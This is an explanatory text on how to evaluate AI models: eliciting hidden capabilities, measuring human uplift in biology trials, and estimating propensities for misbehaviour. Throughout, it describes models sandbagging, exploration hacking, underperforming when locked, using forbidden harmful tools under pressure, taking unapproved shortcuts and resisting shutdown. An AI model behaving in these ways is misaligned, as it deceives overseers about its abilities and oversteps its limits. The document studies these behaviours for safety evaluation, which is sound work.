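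A model might also notice which text it didn't write, imitate the demonstrations during training, and go back to poor work once it produces its own text. Developers could make this harder by mixing human corrections irregularly into the model's own output. They could also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts. But it can only reward strategies that the model tries, and a model could avoid the good ones. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Clymer worries less about exotic ways of interfering with training than about ordinary problems, such as too few demonstrations.

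Sandbagging is also difficult for a model, because deliberately failing only a few tasks leaves a suspicious gap in its abilities, and ordinary training is likely to remove the habit if it fails many. These difficulties are less reassuring for abilities whose normal level nobody can predict, such as fooling a probe that reads the model's internal states.

### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows how much of an ordinary model's ability remains hidden after elicitation. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore built *password-locked models*, which they trained to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password gave a known maximum. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning the models without the password on four kinds of task: writing code, solving mathematics problems, criticising faulty code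 and answering multiple-choice questions.

When the hidden skill involved writing long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, presumably because each answer contains little information. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, even when each area had its own password.

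Locked models fine-tuned on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but often stayed well below their ceiling, however many examples they got. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a safety evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude to bring out its abilities in cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations recovered most of the coding ability. In mathematics it did worse when the locked model imitated a very poor mathematician, because the model then produced hardly any correct solutions to reward.

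These results support fine-tuning as a remedy for one kind of failure, under favorable conditions. The researchers had trained the hidden skill to a high level and then covered it with a simple rule. An ability that a model hides in pursuit of its own goals might be harder to recover. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of training could still be unlocked, but this took two to four times as much data as it did for models locked later. Password-locked models also test only whether elicitation finds abilities that some prompt could reach, not what new tools or large-scale retraining would add.

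Clymer has since proposed making this a standard stress test, with several models that underperform for different reasons. If one elicitation method recovers the ability in all of them, it is more likely to work on a model that sandbags naturally. But the test can only check abilities that developers have already observed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found in 2025 that some models could sandbag when told to. At that point AISI had no evidence of a model trying to sandbag spontaneously. This is somewhat reassuring, but successful sandbagging would leave little evidence.

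### Claims about "AI" in general

A research paper that concludes that "AI cannot diagnose rare diseases" makes an even larger claim of absence, because it concerns the maximum performance across all models available at the time as well as across configurations. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited how well academic studies support such claims. They searched for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026, identified 18,574 that evaluate language models, and compared the models tested with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. They made the comparison using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

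Among the 12,668 papers the audit could score, the median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the frontier, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. Some of the gap comes from using old models, and some from using a cheaper version when a stronger model from the same family was available. Papers also often left out how the model was configured. Only 21% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on. Yet by the audit's estimate, about half of all abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" in general.

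The 10.45-point figure depends partly on guesswork. Fewer than a fifth of full-text papers say when testing took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to impute many of the dates. Among the 746 scored papers that give a date, the median gap is only 3.52 points. Those papers may also be more careful in other ways, but 3.52 is the safer figure to quote for the size of the lag.

The audit also illustrates how losses might compound. It multiplies the effects of weaker models, missing tools and simpler scaffolds to arrive at about 12% of frontier performance. This number deserves little weight because, as Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge, it treats the losses as independent, and four of the comparisons behind it change the model along with the setting. They also didn't rerun any of the studies, so it is still unknown how many of the negative findings a stronger model with better elicitation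 would overturn.

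## How much does a model add to what a person can do?

Measuring what a novice gains from a model takes an experiment on people. For a person j, let Yⱼ(m) be the result if they have the model as well as their other tools, and Yⱼ(o) the result if they have only the other tools. The average uplift is

Δ = E[Yⱼ(m) − Yⱼ(o)],

where E averages over the people in the target population. Of all the quantities that safety evaluators want, this is the closest to an ordinary treatment effect in medicine, with access to the model in place of the drug.

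Unlike a fresh copy of a model, a person who has done a task once remembers it, so evaluators usually have to compare different people. If participants chose their own group, the most motivated might choose to use the model, and they might have done better even without it. Random assignment removes this confounding. Both groups then have the same skill and motivation on average, so the difference between their mean results is an unbiased estimate of the average effect on the people in the trial. Randomisation doesn't make those people resemble real attackers, though, or correct for participants in different groups sharing tips.

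### The comparison arm sets the question

Suppose 2% of novices complete a task with textbooks alone, 10% with internet search, 18% with last year's model and 20% with a new one. The new model's uplift is 18 percentage points over textbooks, 10 over search and 2 over last year's model. All three figures are correct, but the relevant one depends on the question. Someone asking how much language models have changed the threat needs the comparison with search, while a company deciding whether another release would increase the threat needs the comparison with models people can already use.

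Before releasing its model Beam, the developer Reflection tested how much it would add to what people could already do with an existing model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a small group of novices wrote plans for a biological task with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, another developer's model. Graders scored the plans against a rubric, and the plans written with Beam scored lower. This is some evidence that Beam adds little to what Kimi K3 already offers, but it can't show how much either model adds to a search engine. If every developer compares its model only with the previous one, ten releases could each raise scores by two points, for a total of twenty, without any of them looking alarming.

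An internet-only control arm is getting harder to create. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines increasingly include AI and that control participants can use a chatbot outside study hours. Researchers can block these tools, but then the control arm no longer reflects how most people use the internet.

### The case for testing people

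*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should routinely measure *harmful capability uplift*, the extra ability to cause harm that a user gains from a model over conventional tools. Benchmarks test only the model. Human raters judge how harmful its answers are but don't try to use them. Red teams often stop once the model has produced something harmful, so they don't learn whether a user could have acted on it or could have found it with a search engine.

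They recommend at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. The model-alone condition shows whether participants contributed anything or just passed on its answers. As the main measure they propose the ratio

U = HAI / H,

the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it. If nobody can do the task unaided, U is infinite, and they treat this as a warning that the model has created a new capability.

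The ratio is easy to read, but it doesn't show how many more people succeed. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% gives U = 5, while a rise from 10% to 40% gives only U = 4, although the second rise adds 75 times as many successful people. The estimate of U is also unreliable when successes are rare. If none of 76 control participants succeeds and at least one participant with the model does, the estimated U is infinite, yet a true success rate of almost 4% would produce such a control group one time in twenty. Reporting both success rates lets readers calculate either the ratio or the difference.

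*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) turns the four kinds of validity, plus a principle of transparency, into 33 recommendations. Researchers should justify their control condition, give both arms the same interface except for the AI, and choose one overall criterion for success in advance. A claim should state the people and task, the access they were assigned, the effect and its interval, the comparison, and the period. Nobody has yet tested whether following these guidelines improves research.

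The guidelines set a threshold of p < 0.005 for new causal claims, because false positives in a young field can set bad precedents. But Vaccaro and colleagues think a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, so they want trials with at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter, at the usual threshold of 0.05. They seem right for safety decisions, since a stricter threshold makes it easier for a dangerous model to pass with "no significant uplift".

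The number of people a trial needs depends on how large an uplift would matter. If 5% of the control arm succeeds, a trial needs roughly 80 people per arm to detect a fivefold increase with 95% power, and roughly 700 per arm to detect a doubling.

### When participants don't follow the plan

Unlike software, people don't always follow their assignment in a study. Some participants given the model will ignore it, some in the control arm will use a model anyway, and some will quit. These are intercurrent events as defined in the clinical guideline E9(R1), and the team has to decide how its estimand treats them.

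Suppose a trial assigns 100 novices to each arm. In the model arm, 70 people use the model and 21 of them succeed. The other 30 ignore it, perhaps because they feel confident without it, and 6 of them succeed. In the control arm, nobody has access to the model, and 13 people succeed.

The *effect of offering access*, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect, compares everyone as assigned. It is 27% − 13% = 14 points. The *effect of using the model* is larger, because the offer made no difference to the 30 who ignored it. The whole gain of 14 successes per 100 people must have come from the 70 users, so the effect on them is

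14 / 0.70 = 20 points.

We can check this because randomisation should give the control arm about 30 people who would also have ignored the model, and about 6 of them should succeed. That leaves 7 successes among the 70 who would have used it, a rate of 10%, compared with 30% for the people who did use it.

Simpler comparisons go wrong because they compare people who chose to use the model with a group made up partly or entirely of people who wouldn't. Subtracting the control arm's 13% from the users' 30% gives 17 points, and subtracting the 20% for those who ignored the model gives 10.

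The 20-point estimate applies only to the kind of person who uses the model when offered it, and it assumes that the offer affects results only through use. This assumption can fail because participants know which arm they are in, and may try harder or give up sooner because of it. Use is also a matter of degree, so if the team counts only heavy users, some of the supposed non-users will have benefited too, and the division will overstate the effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends reporting the effect of the offer as the main result and the effect of use as a check. The effect of use is closer to what a security official needs when considering a determined attacker, who presumably won't ignore a useful tool.

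Dropout is harder to correct for, because the results of people who leave may be missing. Analysing only those who finished breaks the randomisation if the model affects who stays. For instance, if struggling novices quit the control arm while similar novices stay because the model helps them, the remaining control participants will be more able on average than those with the model, and the model will look less useful than it is.

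### Two studies of novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, from the research group Active Site. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial estimates what the models add without that protection. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and the people assessing their work didn't know who had used a model.

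The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three laboratory tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions, 13 in the model arm and 12 in the control arm. The main analysis kept them in their assigned groups. On one task, 68.8% of the whole model arm succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the whole control arm (P = 0.059). Among regular attenders, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). The result for attenders is significant at the usual 0.05 level, but it no longer compares the full randomized groups. Only four control participants reported using AI, and excluding them changed no conclusion.

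Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found much larger gains on computer-based biology tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They tested 57 novices on eight sets of problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with models. The headline figure of 4.16 times (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds, and the ratio of accuracies is about 3.5. The design was only partly random. Ten participants alternated between the two conditions in a fixed order, while the other 47 worked in separate groups.

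People with models did no better on one set of problems, scoring 0.53 against the control group's 0.58. Everyone working on that set received the key published paper. Mistakes in the instructions complicate this result, but it fits the point about comparison arms, because a model adds less when people already have the crucial document.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests, based on these studies, that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. That is plausible, but the studies also differ in their participants, duration and scoring, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the type of work.

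### What an inconclusive result rules out

The interval around Active Site's main result includes both a fall in the success rate to a quarter and a rise to more than double, so the result doesn't show that the models made no difference. When planning the trial, the team assumed that 18.8% of the control arm would succeed. Far fewer did, and by Hong and colleagues' own calculation, this left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

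The interval does exclude a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of an effect worth detecting. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, a gain of 15 points and a ratio of 2.25. The observed counts are compatible with anything from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 7, so they rule out the predicted gain in points but not the predicted ratio. Whether the trial refuted the forecast therefore depends on whether the estimand is a difference or a ratio.

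Other data from the trial suggest a modest benefit. Participants with AI models were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The team afterwards fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together and estimated a 1.4-fold increase on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because this analysis was exploratory, it is more useful for deciding what to test next than for estimating the size of the effect.

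*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's work instead of pursuing statistical power. Such descriptions help researchers find out why a model helped or failed. But a developer that cites a trial as evidence of low risk is making a claim about the size of the uplift, which only a sufficiently narrow interval around the estimate can support.

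### What the trials miss

A trial with novices provides little evidence about how much a model would help experts. Experts may gain less than novices because they already know most of what the model offers, or more because they can spot its errors and ask better questions. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the Active Site trial, writes in a post for METR (2026) that trials with expert teams would be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in novel research is difficult to define.

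Real attackers also differ from paid volunteers in motivation and time. Active Site's participants had 156 hours and weren't allowed to study at home, whereas an attacker might spend a year and learn to use the models far better. An average over ordinary novices can miss a large effect on the few most persistent people, who may account for most of the danger. On the other hand, the laboratory supplied equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run such trials. One pointed out that finding no uplift on one route to harm doesn't rule out uplift on others.

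The trial ended in August 2025, but the paper did not appear until February 2026. Righetti counts four new frontier models released during the trial, and participants received some of them partway through, so the treatment changed too. In November 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, reported on the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice of a kind that 2026 models no longer give. If bad advice held people back more than poor manual skill did, a repeat of the trial could find considerably more uplift.

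Righetti proposes running a large trial about every six months and using cheaper benchmarks in between. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, but he considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fitting a regression to earlier trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. Its predictions would be mostly guesswork for now, because there have been so few trials and their estimates are so uncertain.

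Testing models alone is faster and cheaper than testing people who use them, but no fixed adjustment converts a model's score into what a person will achieve with it. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Active Site's participants had o3 available throughout, yet they had trouble getting good advice and acting on it, which a test of the model alone would have missed. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with models scored 0.42 on one benchmark where models alone scored 0.61, but on another they scored 0.28 and the best model alone scored 0.21.

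## What does a propensity evaluation estimate?

The company about to deploy a model on its own network wanted to know how often the model would attack a system without being asked. This rate has to be estimated with the model running roughly as it will in use, whereas capability is the best score in any available configuration. A version retrained to comply with every request may behave differently from the deployed model even when nobody asks it for anything harmful.

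The simplest estimand is the expected rate of a behaviour over a stated distribution of situations. Let Yₛ(d) be 1 if the model shows the behaviour in situation s while running in the deployment configuration d, and 0 if it doesn't. If D is the distribution of situations, the propensity is

R(D) = E[Yₛ(d)], with s drawn from D.

Suppose an agent can finish 999 of every 1,000 tasks by an authorised route, and it never breaks a rule in these. In the remaining task no authorised route works, and the agent breaks a rule 5% of the time. Then R is 0.001 × 0.05, or 1 in 20,000. If half the scenarios in a test suite lacked a working authorised route, the measured rate would be 2.5%, which is 500 times as high. That figure is correct for the suite's own D, but forecasting the rate in deployment also requires an estimate of how often authorised routes fail there.

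An evaluator also has to decide what counts as one situation. An agent that breaks a rule in 1 of every 1,000 actions will do so at least once in about 18% of tasks that take 200 actions, if the actions are independent.

### Means, worst cases and long deployments

Some decisions depend on how often a model misbehaves when it has the means and the opportunity. Suppose agents receive an administrator password in one run in 1,000 and misuse it in 4% of those runs. The overall rate is 1 in 25,000, but a company planning to give every agent a password needs the 4%. That figure could still mislead the company if administrators have so far handed out passwords only for closely supervised work, because it would partly reflect the supervision. To find out what agents would do with a password in ordinary work, the evaluator has to give them one during ordinary work and observe what they do.

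A red team usually looks for the *worst rate over any plausible situation*:

W(S) = max over s in S of E[Yₛ(d)],

where S is the set of situations that count as plausible. Like the capability K, W depends on which set we specify, and a search can only bound it from below. If a red team tries a thousand scenarios and finds one in which the model sabotages its user's work 60% of the time, and fresh runs confirm the figure, then W is at least about 60%. R could still be tiny, because that scenario may almost never come up.

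When a single occurrence would be a disaster, the relevant quantity is the *chance of at least one occurrence in a deployment of n runs*. If the runs are independent and each has probability p, this is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one occurrence in a million runs is 99.995%, and the company should expect about ten. Keeping the chance below 1% would require a rate of about 1 in 100 million. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, by testing alone, would take about 300 million runs with no occurrences.

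The chance of seeing the behaviour at all depends on whether the runs are independent. Suppose the million runs come from 1,000 customers with 1,000 runs each, and each customer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of having a setup that triggers the behaviour every time. The average rate is still 1 in 100,000 and the expected number of occurrences is still ten. But there is now only about a 1% chance that any customer has the setup, and a customer who does will see the behaviour 1,000 times.

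### Propensity as a latent trait

All these quantities describe what a model does in particular situations. Psychologists often go further and explain a person's behaviour by a trait, such as risk aversion, that persists across situations. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models.

They start from item response theory, a family of statistical models widely used for exams. In a standard version, a test-taker with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

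P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and a sets how steep it is. More ability always helps. Propensities are different, because a model can have too much or too little of them. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question an *ideal band* with a lower limit L and an upper limit U, and multiply two logistic curves:

P = A · σ(a(θ − L)) · σ(a(U − θ)).

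Success is likely when θ lies inside the band and unlikely far outside it. The factor A and an adjustment that steepens the curve for narrow bands set the probability to 1 in the middle of the band and close to 0.5 at each limit. If U goes to infinity, more of the trait never lowers the probability of success, and the formula reduces to the one for ability.

One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best on average. A model that is too risk-seeking takes the 1% chance of $500, and one that is too risk-averse takes the $10. On a scale where higher numbers mean more aversion to risk, the band runs from −3 to 1. With a base slope of 1, the formula gives a success probability of 100% at −1, about 54% at either end of the band and about 4% at 3.

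The researchers tested twelve models on four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge. They wrote a rubric for each, and GPT-4.1 used it to assign a band to every question. The questions were easy so that models would rarely get one wrong for lack of ability. The researchers then used seven system prompts to push each model towards levels from −3 to +3, and estimated θ from which questions it got right.

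The estimates mostly followed the prompts. The correlation between the requested and estimated levels was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. Eight of the eleven exceptions were for introversion, where one model's correlation was only 0.12.

The team trained classifiers to predict which questions a model would answer correctly, to test whether propensities help predict performance. One set of 360 questions mixed answerable questions with ones the supplied text couldn't answer. Accuracy was measured by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When models were prompted to be neutral, classifiers using ratings of the capabilities each question required averaged 0.673. Adding a rating for ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge, raised the average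 to 0.689. On six existing benchmarks, propensity ratings added 0.019 when the classifier was tested on a benchmark it hadn't trained on, and 0.0015, which could easily be chance, when it had trained on questions from all six.

These gains are small, and they came from adding ratings of the questions, not the models' estimated θ. They show that some questions require the right disposition as well as ability, but they are weaker evidence that a θ measured on one set of questions describes the same model elsewhere.

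*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extended the method to 28 propensities, including need for power, Machiavellianism and conformity. It was released with rubrics and 8,376 three-option questions. GPT-4o wrote the questions and stored an intended band with each, and GPT-5.1 judged the bands without access to the stored ones. Both limits of the band matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions and were within one level for 83.2%. The paper doesn't estimate any AI system's propensities, and agreement between two language models about what a question demands can't show that the models being tested have the trait.

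### Propensity as behaviour in stated situations

On the rival view, an evaluation measures only how often a model did something in the situations its designers built. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) take this approach to behaviours such as resisting shutdown and acquiring resources. They label actions by type without making claims about what caused them.

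The agents work at a computer terminal on seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, a cloud service is about to run out of budget. The agent can follow the procedure by reducing the service's size and requesting an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the required approval. Each task has eight versions that vary conditions such as monitoring and permission. Ten models each ran every version three times and took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs (5.1%).

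That average combines very different rates across models and tasks. Two Gemini models account for about two thirds of the cases, with a combined rate of roughly 17%, against about 2% for the other eight models. Three of the seven tasks account for 85% of the cases. The average also depends on giving the eight versions equal weight. In two of them the rules permit the shortcut, so some of the 86 cases may not be misbehaviour. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn against comparing their rate with the one from a similar study of scheming, because the two studies count different behaviours over different sets of runs.

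The choice between the two views depends on how consistent models are. If misbehavior were determined only by how strongly a situation encourages it and how prone a model is to it, all models would misbehave most in the same situations. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested twelve model versions on nine evaluations and estimated how much of the reliable variation across situations was specific to one model. The share was only about 10% for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), but reached about 97% for tests of whether agents keep to a policy. Traits with ideal bands can explain some of this, since reckless and timid models fail on different questions. But a single number per model probably can't describe policy violations well.

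If a system prompt of a few sentences can move θ from one end of the scale to the other, as in Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' experiment, then θ describes the model together with its prompt. A trait estimate, like a rate, therefore needs a stated configuration. It is more useful than a rate only once it has been shown to predict behaviour in new situations, and that evidence is still missing for dangerous behaviour.

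### What would a model do with a dangerous tool?

Current models may lack the ability to do certain kinds of harm, which makes their willingness to do it hard to observe. Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) address this in *PropensityBench* by giving models simulated tools with dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (a model's spread or replication of itself). They aim to estimate how often models would choose to do harm if they had the means.

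In each scenario, the agent gets a task and two tools that would both complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbid using the harmful tool and explain the consequences of doing so. Whenever the agent calls the safe tool correctly, it gets an error message attributing the failure to the backend system, so only the harmful tool can finish the task. The agent then receives up to twelve messages that apply increasing pressure and come from increasingly senior people, up to executives and board members. Each of the 979 scenarios has six kinds of pressure, which concern deadlines, money, scarce resources, the agent's own survival, the prospect of more power and weak oversight. A run counts as a failure if the agent calls the harmful tool at any point.

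The table gives the failure rates, in per cent, for five of the twelve models, all released in 2025 or earlier. In the last column, the harmful tool has a harmless-sounding name, but its function and the warnings about it are the same.

| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 40.3 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 47.1 |
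| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6 | 46.9 | 64.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored almost the same without pressure but differed by more than 65 points under pressure, so a test without pressure would have missed most of the difference. The effect of the name suggests that several models reacted more to alarming words than to the stated consequences. General ability predicted the results poorly, as the correlation between the models' scores and their ratings on a popular chatbot leaderboard was only about 0.10.

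The rise from 18.6% to 46.9% doesn't isolate the effect of pressure, however, because a full run gives the agent thirteen rounds in which to fail and the run without pressure gives it only one. An agent with a constant 5% chance of using the harmful tool in each round would fail 49% of the time over thirteen rounds, even if it ignored every message. Many failures came immediately after a pressure message (more than 90% for some models), which suggests that the messages matter. A control group that got the same number of neutral messages would show how much of the rise is due to pressure.

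The protocol also continues after an agent declines. GPT-4o gave up on the task at about half of all pressure levels, yet it still used the harmful tool in 46.1% of scenarios. In many real deployments, its first refusal would have ended the run or brought in a person. The scores are therefore best read as rates for an agent that has a dangerous tool, no working alternative and an employer who keeps pressing after it refuses. This is a useful stress test that falls somewhere between R and W.

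### Can a questionnaire reveal how an agent acts?

Asking a model what it would do takes almost no work compared with building such scenarios. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, describe anticipating a model's tendencies from easily run psychometric tests as critical for safe deployment. Such tests can reveal those tendencies only if the model's answers predict its behaviour.

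*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* identifies two assumptions behind such tests. The answers have to carry over from the bare model to an agent in a scaffold, and from the situations described to the many others that occur in use. The paper concentrates on the scaffold and lists four ways in which an agent differs from a model filling in a questionnaire:

- *Inputs.* A questionnaire might tell the model that a safer version will replace it tomorrow and ask whether it would copy itself. A deployed agent would find the same news in one email, among lunch plans and a fire safety policy.
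- *Outputs.* The questionnaire usually offers a few ready-made options, while the agent has to put together its own plan from many small actions, each of which may look harmless.
- *Interaction.* An agent sees the results of its actions and adapts to them over many steps.
- *Internal processing.* The scaffold gives it memory and prompts it to plan.

The paper cites experiments in which models refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried them out when running as agents. It concedes that the evidence is preliminary and that questionnaires may be valid for risks confined to chat.

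Direct comparisons of words and actions mostly support the critique. When Sehwag and colleagues asked models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tools, the models said no in more than 99% of scenarios. These answers show that the models knew the rules, not that they predicted their own behaviour wrongly. *AgentHabit* (2026) compares behaviour with self-description more directly. Models chose "explicit admission" as their way of correcting themselves in 96.4% of answers, but did this in only 22.9% of the observed cases.

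Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict their own rates of behaviour under different conditions and correlated the predictions with the measured rates. The average correlation was 0.04 when the models were given only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they were given the exact test questions. But asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well, at 0.28, and averaging the measured behaviour of other models gave 0.53. On tests where a high rate is harmful, the models also predicted rates about 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

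The best reply is that a questionnaire can ask models to choose between actions instead of describing themselves. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) presents models with 3,000 dilemmas and infers their priorities among 16 values from the actions they choose. These priorities predicted risky choices in the dilemmas and risky behaviour on HarmBench, a separate test of harmful requests. Blandfort and Pawar themselves cite several studies in which stated preferences or values predicted behaviour in particular settings, including one from AISI by Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*. On this view, the answers only have to predict what a model does, whether or not it can describe itself accurately.

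This is a fair standard, and some questionnaires could meet it. Blandfort and Pawar's correlations concern which conditions bring out a behaviour in a given model, so a questionnaire could fail their test and still rank models correctly by risk. But HarmBench mostly tests what models write in reply to a request, which is much closer to answering a questionnaire than to working for weeks with real tools. To check whether questionnaire answers predict agents' actions, researchers could include models that they have deliberately trained to misbehave as agents, since a questionnaire that can't pick them out isn't measuring the propensity.

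### Unwilling or unable?

A model that never sabotages its user's work may be unwilling to do so, or it may be trying and failing. The rate of successful sabotage is the product of two quantities:

P(sabotage succeeds) = P(model tries) × P(success, given that it tries).

An evaluator who records only successful sabotage can't distinguish a model that attempts it in 2% of runs and always succeeds from one that attempts it in 40% of runs and succeeds in one attempt out of twenty. Both succeed in 2% of runs. If each model's successor tries as often as the original but never fails, the rate of successful sabotage will stay at 2% for the first and rise to 40% for the second.

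Recording attempts separately helps, and so does making the harmful action easy, as PropensityBench does with its ready-made tools. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues score task completion and use of the shortcut separately, because a model can take the shortcut and still fail the task. These steps don't entirely remove the effect of ability. An agent that never notices the shortcut won't try it, and one that misreads a policy may break it by accident. A more capable agent could also hold back because it realises it would get caught.

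The same problem affects tests of honesty. If an evaluator counts every false statement as dishonest, models will seem to become more honest as they learn more facts. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) instead counts outputs that contradict the model's own knowledge. This definition is better, but it requires the evaluator to determine what knowledge the model has, which is a capability question.

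Unwillingness also distorts capability scores, because refusals and sandbagging are propensities that look like a lack of ability. Slama and colleagues point out that researchers in earlier experiments typically told models how to act, so the behaviour may reflect obedience rather than the models' own preferences. An experiment that instructs a model to sandbag shows that it can, but not whether it would do so without the instruction.

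This ambiguity can remain even when researchers try to change a propensity. When Romero-Alvarado and colleagues prompted Llama 3.2 to answer beyond its knowledge, it stayed on the cautious side of the ultracrepidarianism scale. They couldn't tell whether the model was able to follow the prompt but didn't, or was unable to follow it.

Evaluators can narrow the possible explanations by running the same scenario with and without an instruction to misbehave. If a model sabotages the work in 70% of runs when told to and in none of 300 runs without the instruction, inability is a poor explanation for the zero, though the model may have recognised the test. If it also fails to sabotage the work when told to, the zero is weak evidence about its willingness. If it refuses the instruction, the evaluator can repeat the instructed runs with a version trained to comply, since those runs measure only ability.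 The uninstructed runs have to use the model that the company will deploy.

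## How far do question format and scaffolding move the score?

Evaluators often test a model in one configuration and draw conclusions about another. They may give it multiple-choice questions without a scaffold, even though users will ask it for free text and companies will run it inside a scaffold. The resulting error depends on how much changing the format or the scaffold alone changes the score. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras of Harvard University measured both effects using the same models and test items.

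Gringras tested six models in their February 2026 versions: Mistral Large 2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The 2,617 items came from four safety benchmarks:

- *BBQ* tests for social bias with short passages about people from different groups. Some passages contain the answer. In others the right answer is that nobody can tell, and naming a person suggests a bias.
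- *TruthfulQA* has questions that many people get wrong because of a common misconception.
- The *sycophancy* items describe a user with strong opinions who asks for the model's view. The model passes if it doesn't simply agree.
- *XSTest and OR-Bench* mix harmful requests with harmless ones that sound harmful, and the model should refuse only the harmful ones.

Each model answered the items directly and in three scaffolds. After exclusions, mostly of runs sent to the wrong version of Gemini, 60,112 scored runs remained. Gringras had registered the hypotheses and main analysis in advance, and had decided to treat average differences within 2 percentage points as equivalent. The "sycophancy" items in the first registered plan lacked construct validity because they turned out to ask for facts about AI systems. Gringras replaced them and kept the old ones as a control.

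### Multiple choice and free text

In the format experiment, five of the models answered 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The table shows the percentage of safe or correct answers.

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
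| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

Models look safer and less knowledgeable with open-ended questions, so no single correction converts one format's scores into the other's. The control had only ten items, and its difference between formats could be anything from −16 to +15 points, so it doesn't show that format has no effect on factual questions.

A plausible explanation for the two directions is that multiple-choice sycophancy items show the model the flattering answer, while multiple-choice knowledge questions are easier because the right answer is listed. Part of the MMLU gap arose because a few questions referred to options that the open version no longer contained. Removing three such questions shrinks the gap in the direct runs from 8.8 points to 6.0.

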